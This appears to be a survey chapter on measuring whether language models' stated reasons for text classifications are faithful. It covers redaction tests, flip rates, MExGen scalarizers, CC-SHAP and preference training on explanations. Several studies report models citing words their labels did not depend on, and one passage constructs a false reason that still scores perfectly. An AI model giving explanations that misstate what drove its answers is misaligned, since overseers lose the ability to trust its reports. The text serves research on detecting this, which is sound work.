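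## Deleting the words a language model says it relied on

When a language model cites words from a text as the reason for its label, an experimenter can hide those words and ask for the label again. The label should change if it depended on them. This is the idea behind ERASER's comprehensiveness measure, except that here the model itself chooses the words.

In an early test of this, Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own word scores with leave-one-out and LIME scores for the same sentences from film reviews. The three did about equally well in tests of faithfulness, although they often differed on which words mattered. ChatGPT's scores took much less computation because it wrote them along with the label.

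When explanations disagree but score the same, the tie may reflect the test more than the explanations. Most single-word deletions had left ChatGPT's confidence unchanged, so a deletion test could hardly separate a good choice of words from a bad one. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, attributed this to ChatGPT's poorly calibrated confidence and importance scores, and to its tendency not to label a text positive or negative when information was missing. They dropped the scores and made use of that tendency by letting models answer "unknown".

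### Classifying the redacted text in a fresh session

For a film review, the test has four steps:

1. The model labels the review "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The prompt warns that some words may be redacted.
2. In a new session, the model lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces each listed word with the placeholder [REDACTED].
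4. In another new session, the model labels the redacted review, using the same prompt as in step 1. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review.

The separate sessions matter because a chat model that can see the earlier request might change its answer just to fit the conversation.

Step 2 also accounts for redundant evidence. It requires the model to list enough words that deleting them makes the label impossible to determine, so a model that lists only "great" for Review B rightly fails the test.

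Madsen and colleagues also tried two other types of explanation. In one, the model writes out the redacted text. In the other, it edits the text so that the label would be the opposite (a counterfactual). They tested Llama 2 with 70 and 7 billion parameters, Falcon with 40 and 7 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The texts were 25,000 film reviews, 1,000 simple generated stories with questions (bAbI-1), 600 longer stories with multiple-choice questions (MCTest), and 277 paragraphs paired with a statement that may or may not follow from them (RTE). They kept only the texts that a model had labelled correctly.

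No model was faithful for every task and type of explanation. With word lists, the larger Llama 2 did well only on bAbI-1 and RTE, while Mistral did far better than any other model on film reviews. With counterfactual edits, Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only on film reviews, and Falcon never did well. On film reviews, the most faithful type of explanation was the counterfactual edit for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the redacted text for the larger Falcon. Rewording the prompts, even to ask what "a human" would answer, made little difference to the larger Llama 2. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

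Madsen and colleagues caution that a failure shows only that a particular prompt didn't produce a faithful explanation. A pass is also limited evidence, because the test doesn't penalize a model for redacting words that don't matter. One RTE paragraph reports that Microsoft raised the storage limit of its Hotmail service to 250MB, following Google, Yahoo and Lycos. The model had to check the statement that Hotmail raised its storage to 250MB. Llama 2 redacted "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also the names of all three rivals, which have no bearing on the statement. It then answered "unknown", so the explanation passed. A model could even pass by redacting the entire paragraph, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see any model do so.

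The placeholders may also have contributed to the answer "unknown". When the researchers used [REMOVED] instead of [REDACTED] for the Hotmail paragraph, Llama 2's answer included a remark that several blank spaces made the question hard to answer. That remark is itself a stated reason, so it is weak evidence, but a text full of gaps does make "unknown" a more likely answer, whichever words are missing.

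Madsen and colleagues argue that the placeholders cause no problem. They got similar results with word lists and self-written redactions, and they regard the self-written redactions as in-distribution because the model produced them. This isn't convincing, since a model can write text on request that is quite unlike anything it has learned to classify, and both versions contain the same placeholders.

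### Models that give almost every text the same label

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a simpler reason why a label may stay the same when words are masked. They asked Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to classify texts and cite the words that mattered. They then masked those words and recorded how often the label changed (the flip rate). As a check, they also masked every word of the input.

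On e-SNLI and on FEVER, a set of claims to verify against evidence, masking every word changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama 2's labels. Both Llama models answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. Masking only the words a model named therefore could not have changed many labels there, even if it had correctly named the words it relied on.

Discarding wrong answers, as Madsen and colleagues did, doesn't remove this bias. A model that always answers "entailment" is right only on the entailment pairs, so the remaining examples all have that label. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect this bias is why earlier researchers found that faithfulness depended so much on the model and the task. It may explain some of those results, but Fayyaz and colleagues didn't repeat the earlier tests, in which even a biased model could still answer "unknown".

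To address this, they fine-tuned the models, training them further on each classification task. They compared the words the models cited with words chosen by attribution methods such as Input×Gradient, which combines a token's internal representation with how sensitive the output is to it. For each method, they masked at most as many words as human annotators had marked. The table gives flip rates for the fine-tuned models on e-SNLI and for the original models on MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies of medical professionals to be classified by occupation.

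| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | e-SNLI: Llama 2 | e-SNLI: Llama 3 | MedicalBios: Mistral | MedicalBios: Llama 2 | MedicalBios: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| Input×Gradient | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
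| All | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 71.0% | 67.6% |

After fine-tuning, Input×Gradient beat the words the models themselves cited, for all three models on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama 3 cited did worse than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

Fine-tuning may also have put the models' explanations at a disadvantage, because it taught the models to classify better without training them to explain how they do it. On e-SNLI, agreement between the words Llama 3 cited and the words people had marked fell from 43 to 30 after fine-tuning, on a scale of 0 to 100. The MedicalBios columns avoid this problem, because the original models already labelled 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly. In those columns, all three models' choices beat random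 words, and Llama 3's also beat Input×Gradient. The Input×Gradient result is only suggestive because there were so few biographies, but it is evidence against the idea that attribution methods always choose better.

The row for masking every word helps in interpreting the other rows. A model may still give its original label by default or by chance when every word is masked, so masking the words in even a perfect explanation can't be expected to change the label 100% of the time.

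### Formatting tokens among the top scores

Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite ranking in the latest version of their comparison. They used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral without fine-tuning, and considered only texts that a model had labelled correctly. Some texts were sentences from film reviews. Others were news articles, averaging 945 tokens, which the models checked for signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Brandl and Eberle masked more and more of the chosen tokens and measured the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative.

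The gap fell fastest with the words the models had cited, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. These words were at least as effective as the ones human annotators had marked, and more effective than those chosen by two attribution methods, Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation (which traces an output back through the network layer by layer).

The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. In the news articles, they also gave high scores to fragments like "Reuters", "CNN" and parts of web addresses. A high score for the opening marker may well be accurate, since models need such markers to process a text, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which evidence of forced labour the model found. The comparison is also uneven, because the attribution methods scored the entire prompt, while the models could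 cite only words from the text.

The order of masking also favored the models. A model's list doesn't rank its words, so Brandl and Eberle tested the cited words and masked those with the largest measured effect first. For the attribution methods, they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the cited words in random order, the fall was less pronounced. The steepest curves therefore show that the models' lists include some very influential words, but not that the models could pick those words out from the rest of the list.

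In the long articles, masking the first words sometimes narrowed the gap, and masking more widened it again. Brandl and Eberle suggest that these articles contain conflicting evidence, so that removing one influential phrase changes the meaning of others. A model's stated reason could therefore contain the right phrases and still look less faithful as an experimenter masks more of them.

Fayyaz and colleagues' findings conflict only partly with Brandl and Eberle's. They found the models' own choices weakest in fine-tuned models on e-SNLI, but their result for the original Llama 3, which was already good at its task, fits with Brandl and Eberle's. It seems that models that can already do a task without further training often cite words that matter to their labels, though not necessarily the most important ones.

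### The decision-changing rate

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) replaced the masked words instead of leaving gaps. The model labels a review and lists the one to five words most important to its label. A program masks those words, and the same model fills each gap with a word or short phrase meant to flip the sentiment. The model then labels the new review. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label flips.

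The researchers tested whether a model names better words if it first writes a counterfactual edit of the review and compares the two versions. They used Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 reviews from each of three sources.

| Reviews | Words named | Llama 3, asked directly | Llama 3, after an edit | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o, after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | 82% | 82% | 69% | 69% |
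| SST-2 | 1 | 70% | 71% | 62% | 69% |
| IMDB | 3 | 65% | 70% | 44% | 46% |
| IMDB | 5 | 72% | 75% | 68% | 70% |

In this version of the method, which the researchers recommend, writing an edit never made the result worse. But most of the gains were only a few reviews out of 100, so chance could explain many of them.

Deleting just three words reversed the model's classification of many IMDB reviews, even though the reviews averaged 213 words. Llama 3 changed its answer more often than GPT-4o, which Tan and colleagues attribute to weaker reasoning that makes a model easier to sway. If they are right, the flip rate partly measures how easily a model changes its answer, so a higher rate doesn't always mean a better explanation.

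A more basic problem, which LIME-LLM shares, is that when a model fills a gap with a word meant to fit a particular label, the new word can change the label even if the original word contributed nothing. The decision-changing rate therefore shows that rewriting the selected words can reverse the label, not that the original label depended on them. Tan and colleagues compared their methods only with each other, so it is unclear how often rewriting random words would also have reversed the label.

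### Training models to cite the word that matters

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used deletion results as training data. They scored each word in a text by leave-one-out, replacing it with [REDACTED] and measuring how much the probability of the model's own label dropped. They treated the highest-scoring word as the correct one-word explanation and trained the model to give it. In other training examples, the task was to redact that word, or to replace it so that the label changed.

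The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. Each was trained on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other skills. The table shows how often the model's label changed when the word it had named was redacted.

| Model | Tweets, sentiment | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News, topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
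| 7B after training | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13B before training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13B after training | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

Training on explanations helped in five of the six cases. Models trained on the correct labels instead of explanations improved little or got worse, so the gains didn't come from extra training on the task.

The highest possible score on this test was well below 100%. Doi and colleagues redacted the highest-scoring word in each of 1,000 tweets, meaning the word whose redaction most lowers the probability of the predicted label. The label changed in 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. With two labels, if redacting any single word can reverse the prediction, redacting the highest-scoring word will also reverse it. So for about two thirds of the tweets, no one-word explanation could have passed. The 7B model's scores, 12% before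 training and 30% after, should therefore be compared with roughly 34%, which makes the score after training very good.

The same limit affects the training data. Every word in a text like Review B scores 0, so the explanation labelled correct is arbitrary. The models learn to name the word whose deletion most weakens the prediction, which may not be the word they used.

Still, the models seem to have learned more than a list of likely answers. Training the 13B model to name important words in tweets also raised its score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. In explanations that passed, the words it cited most included "not", "don't" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Microsoft" for news. When the researchers let the models list any number of words for tweets, the 7B model's score rose from 21.6% to 45.1% and the 13B model's from 23.4% to 43.5%. The benefits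 carried over to new tasks much less reliably for redacted texts and counterfactual edits.

### The case against deletion tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests like these don't suit the explanations that language models write. They give three reasons, each based on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind common tests of faithfulness.

The same model can give different labels and explanations for the same text, so a label that changes after a deletion might have changed anyway. Deletion is still a useful test if researchers label the unchanged text several times and subtract the flips that occur without any deletion. Fayyaz and colleagues and Doi and colleagues turned off random sampling, which makes the results repeatable but can hide how close a decision was, because a label that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives comes out every time, just like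 one that is far more probable.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a flip after removing a cited word may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Fayyaz and colleagues masked random words as well as cited ones. On e-SNLI, masking random words flipped more than a quarter of the fine-tuned models' labels, so a flip after masking cited words was weak evidence that the explanation was faithful. On the biographies, masking random words flipped only 4.5% of Llama 3's labels, while masking the words it had cited flipped 36.9%, a difference too large for general sensitivity to explain.

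Another objection is that deletion tests assume each part of a text contributes independently, while a language model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows. The results support only part of this objection. Leave-one-out does treat words separately, and the work by Doi and colleagues has the same weakness. But most of the tests here hide all the cited words together, which allows for words that work in combination or can replace each other.

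Results for fully masked inputs show that some models ignore the text, although Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards one label, not background knowledge. For such a model, a low flip rate is correct, because its label didn't depend on the cited words. The test fails only at ranking explanations, since every choice of words does equally badly. Masking the whole text first would identify such a model with little computation.

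Herrewijnen and colleagues add that damaged texts can make a model refuse to answer, and that model-written texts may contain hidden patterns the model can exploit. The "unknown" option turns refusals into usable answers, but it risks counting a reaction to the placeholders as evidence that the deleted words mattered. Hidden patterns are most directly a concern for the decision-changing rate, because the same model picks the words, writes their replacements and evaluates the result. Using a second model to write the replacements would reduce that risk.

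## Measuring how words affect a written reason

Hiding the words that a model cites shows whether its label depended on them, but not which words led the model to write that reason. Many free-text reasons also cite no words at all. To find which words influenced a reason, an experimenter has to delete words and record how both the reason and the label change. LIME, SHAP and Anchors can't do this directly. LIME and SHAP fit a formula to numbers, and Anchors checks whether two labels are the same, but reasons such as "The reviewer likes the script" and "The reviewer praises the cast" are neither numbers nor labels.

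The usual solution is to turn the written reason into a number first. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a function that does this a scalarizer. Several exist, partly because deleting a word can affect a model's output in more than one way.

### Three quantities that a deletion can change

Suppose a language model labels Review B, "Great cast, excellent script", as positive and gives the reason "The reviewer calls the cast great". An experimenter then deletes "Great".

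The simplest thing to measure is the probability of the label, as in leave-one-out:

label effect = f(x) − f(x without w)

The experimenter can also measure how likely the model is to give its original reason again, word for word. The model doesn't have to write anything new for this. The experimenter feeds in the shortened review followed by the original reason and reads off the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the reason. For a reason r with T tokens,

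L(r, x) = (1/T) · Σ log p(r_t | x, r_1 … r_{t−1})

reason effect = L(r, x) − L(r, x without w)

If the model gives its label first, the original label should stay in the prompt both times. Otherwise a changed label could make the old reason less likely, and the score would mix the two effects.

Averaging over tokens makes long and short reasons comparable, but it can hide a large change in one word. If the deletion cuts the probability of the final word "great" from 0.5 to 0.005 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other words, the log probability of "great" falls by about 4.6. If each of the six words is one token, the average falls by 0.77. In a 30-token reason, the same change would lower the average by only 0.15.

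Finally, the experimenter can have the model write a new reason r′ for the shortened review and compare it with the old one. A common way is to convert each text into an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the cosine similarity:

sim(r, r′) = e(r) · e(r′) / ( |e(r)| · |e(r′)| )

text effect = 1 − sim(r, r′)

This works even for closed models that return only text.

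The three quantities can differ for the same deletion. Without "Great", the model may be just as confident that Review B is positive and write "The reviewer calls the script excellent". The label effect is then zero, but the reason effect is large because the old reason mentions a word that is no longer in the review. The text effect may be small, since the old and new reasons have similar wording and both describe praise. If the original reason had been "The reviewer praises the film", all three effects might be close to zero, because the review still contains praise.

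### Repeated runs on the unchanged text

The random variation that Herrewijnen and colleagues object to affects written reasons as well as labels. Suppose two reasons for the same unchanged review have a similarity of 0.80, and the reason for the edited review has a similarity of 0.78 to the original reason. Random variation could then account for most of the 0.22 difference that would otherwise be attributed to the edit.

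The remedy is to generate several reasons for the original review and several for the shortened one, then calculate

corrected text effect = (average similarity among the original reasons) − (average similarity between original and new reasons)

In this example the result is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. To check whether such a small difference is more than chance, the experimenter can shuffle the reasons between the two groups many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

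Turning off random sampling only partly solves the problem. If two opening words are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the sentence then follows from that different opening. The reason effect mostly avoids this problem because the reason stays fixed, but it still depends on which reason the model happened to write first.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran a set of published faithfulness tests three times each on the same 100 examples, with seven models. The results varied widely between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time and the tests depend on whether an explanation mentions certain words. A single run is therefore poor evidence about a model, and even poorer evidence about any single reason it gives.

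### MExGen: from paragraphs down to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built their method, MExGen, for summaries and for answers based on a supplied text. They didn't test it on stated reasons, but a stated reason is also text that a model generates from an input, so the same procedure applies. They compared six scalarizers.

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log probability of the original output's tokens, as in the reason effect |
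| Sim | Cosine similarity of the two outputs' embeddings |
| BERT | Similarity of the two outputs, based on matching their tokens |
| BART | How likely a second language model is to write the original output when given the new one |
| SUMM | The same as BART, but with a model trained to summarise |
| Log NLI | How strongly the original output implies the new one, according to a model trained to judge this |

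For a one-token output, Log Prob is the log probability of the label, so it extends the usual measure for classifiers. The other five scalarizers need only the output text. Log NLI measures implication in only one direction, which could be a problem for stated reasons. If deleting words changes the reason from "The reviewer calls the cast great" to "The reviewer likes something", Log NLI may record little change because the first reason implies the second, even though the second has lost most of the content.

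The choice of scalarizer affects which words seem to matter. On news summaries, Sim and BERT ranked parts of the input very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Log Prob's correlation with each of the others was 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob when the probabilities are available, because its explanations performed well whichever scalarizer they used for evaluation. Among the text-only options, BERT came closest to Log Prob.

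In one of their examples, the input is a short biography of Beyoncé, the question is where she was born, and the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". When they cut the biography to its first sentence, which doesn't mention Houston, the answer becomes "Not in the context" and the scalarizer gives 0.01. When they keep everything up to "Houston", the answer stays the same and the scalarizer gives 1.0. When they also delete "and raised", the answer becomes "She was born in Houston" and the scalarizer gives 0.4. The score drops because the answer lost a detail the question didn't ask for, even though the model still names the right city. A scalarizer for stated reasons has the same problem, since it can't distinguish a change in the grounds for a label from a change in incidental detail.

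MExGen saves runs by starting with large pieces of text. It scores whole paragraphs or sentences, splits the few with the highest scores into phrases or words, and scores the text again with the rest left in large units. For a text of 20 sentences with 15 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 300 runs, besides the run on the original. Scoring the sentences first and then splitting the top two takes 68, with 20 in the first round and 48 in the second (18 whole sentences and 30 separate words). However, if two sentences contain the same evidence, deleting either one changes nothing, so MExGen with leave-one-out may never split them.

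C-LIME, a modified version of LIME, reduces this risk by removing only a few units at a time, up to a fixed limit, so its copies stay close to the original and are less likely to be gibberish. It makes five or ten copies per unit instead of thousands in total. With a limit of one, C-LIME would make only the same copies as leave-one-out and would find nothing in Review B. With a limit of two, some copies would lack both "great" and "excellent".

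Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. They summarised the results as the area under the curve, where larger is better. C-LIME beat the SHAP library's partition explainer in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 56.4 to 38.5, for Llama 3 answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Plain leave-one-out was usually close behind C-LIME, so much of the advantage seems to come from dividing the text sensibly and not from the regression. C-LIME also did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and number of runs, though they could make that comparison in only one setting.

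Two language models were also asked to explain their own summaries by ranking numbered parts of the original article by how important they were to the summary.

| Articles | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | Log Prob | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | BART | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
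| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | Log Prob | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | BART | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The comparison favours MExGen because its scores come from deleting text and recording the same scalarizer that the evaluation uses. Pham and colleagues found that such a match can determine which method scores best. The models had to predict the effects of deletions that MExGen actually ran, so DeepSeek-V3's tie with leave-one-out on the CNN/Daily Mail articles is a respectable result. Granite is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so its weaker rankings may not be good evidence about more capable models.

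In a survey of 88 people who work with language models, 57% thought BERT explained the summaries more faithfully and 35% chose Log Prob, although Log Prob had done better in the automatic tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed to people, which is closer to plausibility than to actual faithfulness.

### CC-SHAP: comparing scores for the answer and the reason

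MExGen can show which words affected a reason but not, on its own, whether the reason is faithful. One could also score the words for their effect on the label and compare the two sets of scores. If "not" and "bad" determined the label but the reason depended mostly on "Film", the reason may be unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank do this with Shapley values in a measure called CC-SHAP. The calculation has four steps:

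1. Compute a SHAP score φ for each input token's effect on the probability of the answer.
2. Divide each score by the sum of all their absolute values, which gives ratio(w) = φ(w) / Σ |φ(v)|. The ratios show each token's share, so that answers and explanations with very different probabilities become comparable.
3. Have the model explain its answer, repeat the first two steps for every token of the explanation, and average the ratios for each input token.
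4. Take the cosine similarity between the ratios for the answer and the averaged ratios for the explanation.

The result is 1 if the input tokens have the same relative influence on both, 0 if the two sets of ratios are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

For Review A, "Film is not bad", the SHAP scores for the label are 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Suppose the model explains that the film is "not bad", and the averaged ratios for this reason are 0.2 for "Film", 0 for "is" and 0.4 each for "not" and "bad". Then

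CC-SHAP = (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.4) / (0.707 · 0.6) = 0.94

The score is slightly below 1 because the model needed the word "Film" to write a sentence about the film, although "Film" had no effect on the label. A longer reason that retells more of the text could score even lower in this way and still be true.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives average scores on e-SNLI for explanations the models wrote after answering. "Chat" models have been trained further to follow instructions.

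| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The chat versions mostly did better, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation with model size. But all of these scores are close to 0. It's hard to know how much of that is due to the models, because the SHAP scores are estimates from few runs, about 61 for a text of 30 tokens, and random errors in two sets of scores make them look less alike. High scores are also hard to interpret. Across three of the tasks, the highest score was 0.35, for explanations that GPT-2 wrote before its answers to common-sense questions. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, and it got 49% of those questions right, when guessing would get 50%.

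Other published tests don't settle the matter, because their results also conflict. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all of these tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might use the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them in different ways. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, still use CC-SHAP as one of their two faithfulness measures for free-text explanations.

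### A larger comparison, and training on its results

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses faster methods to make the same kind of comparison for over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. Two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets and wrote five explanations for each answer. The researchers scored the input tokens with LIME, using 500 altered copies, and with layer integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each token as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual text. As the scalarizer, they used the log probability of the whole answer or explanation, summed over its tokens instead of averaged.

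They compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity and by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [ m(m² − 1) ]

Here m is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. The table shows the averages for the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions.

| Method and comparison | Worst of five explanations | Average | Best of five |
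|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME, Spearman | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| Integrated gradients, cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients, Spearman | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

Cosine similarity hardly distinguishes between five explanations of the same answer. This may help explain why CC-SHAP scores stay almost the same between runs even when the model writes different explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as an advantage, and it is useful for comparing models, but a measure that barely changes with the explanation can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

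Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it spreads the explanations' scores further apart. In one example, the smaller model chose "windy" to answer a question about sails. Its highest-scoring explanation (0.25) was that wind fills the sails, and its lowest-scoring one (0.08) digressed to calm seas. But a wide spread can also come from noise. Spearman gives every rank the same importance, so if only three words in a long question matter, the result depends mostly on how the unimportant words are ranked.

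A comparison of the two attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients, suggests a serious problem, such as noise. Admoni and colleagues used both methods to rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. The methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would produce the same two figures. LIME's choice of the explanation most consistent with the answer therefore does not appear to help predict which one integrated gradients would choose.

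They then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of outputs to make a model more likely to produce the better one. Each pair consisted of the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman scores for the same answer. On ECQA with LIME, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.182 to 0.206 and its average worst score from 0.050 to 0.079, while its accuracy fell by less than one point. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average score to 0.107. Models trained on one dataset also improved on others.

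The gains were small, and almost zero on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the worst score went from 0.1083 to 0.1087. They also mostly didn't carry over between attribution methods. A model trained with LIME's scores improved when measured with LIME but hardly at all when measured with integrated gradients or Kernel SHAP, and training with integrated gradients had the same limitation. Admoni and colleagues attribute this to the methods defining importance differently. They argue that the models didn't just learn to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved too, although the training used only Spearman correlation. That argument isn't strong, because both measures use the same LIME scores and a quirk of LIME could raise both.

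### A false reason with a perfect score

Comparing scores has a more basic limitation, which Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) raise in their presentation slides. Attribution tests such as CC-SHAP compare which parts of the input influence the answer and the explanation, but they don't assess what the explanation says. In the accompanying paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, they study whether free-text explanations contain enough information to account for a model's output.

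Review A shows how a false reason could get a high CC-SHAP score. Suppose the model gives the reason "I ignored 'not' and took 'bad' as slang for good". This is false, because deleting "not" would change the label. But the model could hardly have written it if the review didn't contain "not" and "bad". If those two words contribute equally to the reason and the others contribute nothing, the ratios are 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for the label. CC-SHAP is then 1, higher than the 0.94 for the true reason.

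The reason effect would be just as misleading. Deleting "not" would make the false reason much less likely, since the word would no longer be there to mention. This would show that the reason depends on "not", without showing that its claim about "not" is true.

Defenders of these measures mostly accept this point. Parcalabescu and Frank never claimed that a high score proves faithfulness. They see an advantage in not having to interpret the explanation, because automatic judgments of whether two texts mean the same thing are unreliable. Admoni and colleagues reply that testing what an explanation says and testing which input words influenced it complement each other, because an explanation can support an answer and still draw on different words than the answer did.

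Suppose a language model had the same flaw as the newsgroup classifier in the LIME experiments and labelled a message "atheism" because of the header word "Posting", but explained that the writer argues against religion. If the writer does argue against religion, a reader will find nothing wrong with the explanation. Comparing each word's effect on the label with its effect on the explanation could reveal the problem, because the label would depend on "Posting" and the explanation on the argument.

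This supports using such comparisons to find explanations that need a closer look, more than it supports treating a low score as proof of unfaithfulness. A true reason may depend on words that didn't affect the label, and LIME and integrated gradients strongly disagree about which explanations score low. Checking whether what an explanation says about the model's answer is true requires a different test, such as the one in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention.

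## Why a stated reason can stay the same after a deletion

Suppose an experimenter deletes a word from a review and the model seems to give the same reason for its label. The reason may have little to do with how the model chose the label. But it may also be true of both versions of the review, or it may have changed in a way the experimenter didn't measure. An unchanged reason can have at least six causes, which require different checks.

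### Other words carry the same evidence

Suppose the model labels Review B, "Great cast, excellent script", as positive and outputs the reason "The reviewer praises the film". The table shows the result of Review B's rule after each deletion and whether the reason is still true.

| Words deleted | Text that remains | Label | Is the reason still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Great cast, excellent script | positive | yes |
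| Great | cast, excellent script | positive | yes |
| excellent | Great cast, script | positive | yes |
| Great, excellent | cast, script | not positive | no |

A sound model should repeat the reason when either word of praise is deleted and drop it when both are. If it still writes that the reviewer praises the film when the text is only "cast, script", leftover praise can't explain why the reason stayed the same.

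To check for this cause, an experimenter can delete every word that might support the reason and then restore the words one at a time. *LExT* (2025), a set of tests for written explanations, does something similar. The model names five key words, and the researchers replace them all with [REDACTED] and then gradually restore them. LExT treats restoring as a test of whether each word is necessary. That would be a mistake for Review B, where restoring "great" alone brings back the positive label even though the label doesn't need "great". Restoring a word shows whether it is enough to produce the label. In Review A, neither "not" nor "bad" is enough, so restoring each word separately distinguishes the two rules.

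Deleting five words may also be too little. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) redacts five keywords the model named and gives a contextual faithfulness score of 0 if the model doesn't recognise that too little information is left. A long review with ten separate words of praise could easily get a 0, even if the model used all five words it named.

The result also depends on which words the experimenter deletes together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A classifier might label "Not bad, well made" positive if it finds both "not" and "bad", or both "well" and "made". A reason that cites "not" and "bad" has the best possible sufficiency, because those words alone produce the label, but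 a comprehensiveness of 0, because "well made" still produces it after they are deleted. A reason that cites "bad" and "made" has the worst possible sufficiency, because those words don't complete either pair, and the best possible comprehensiveness, because deleting them breaks both pairs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators need to decide what an explanation is meant to show about the model before they choose a measure. If the reason is meant to show only that "not bad" was enough for the label, an unchanged label after deleting "not bad" doesn't count against it.

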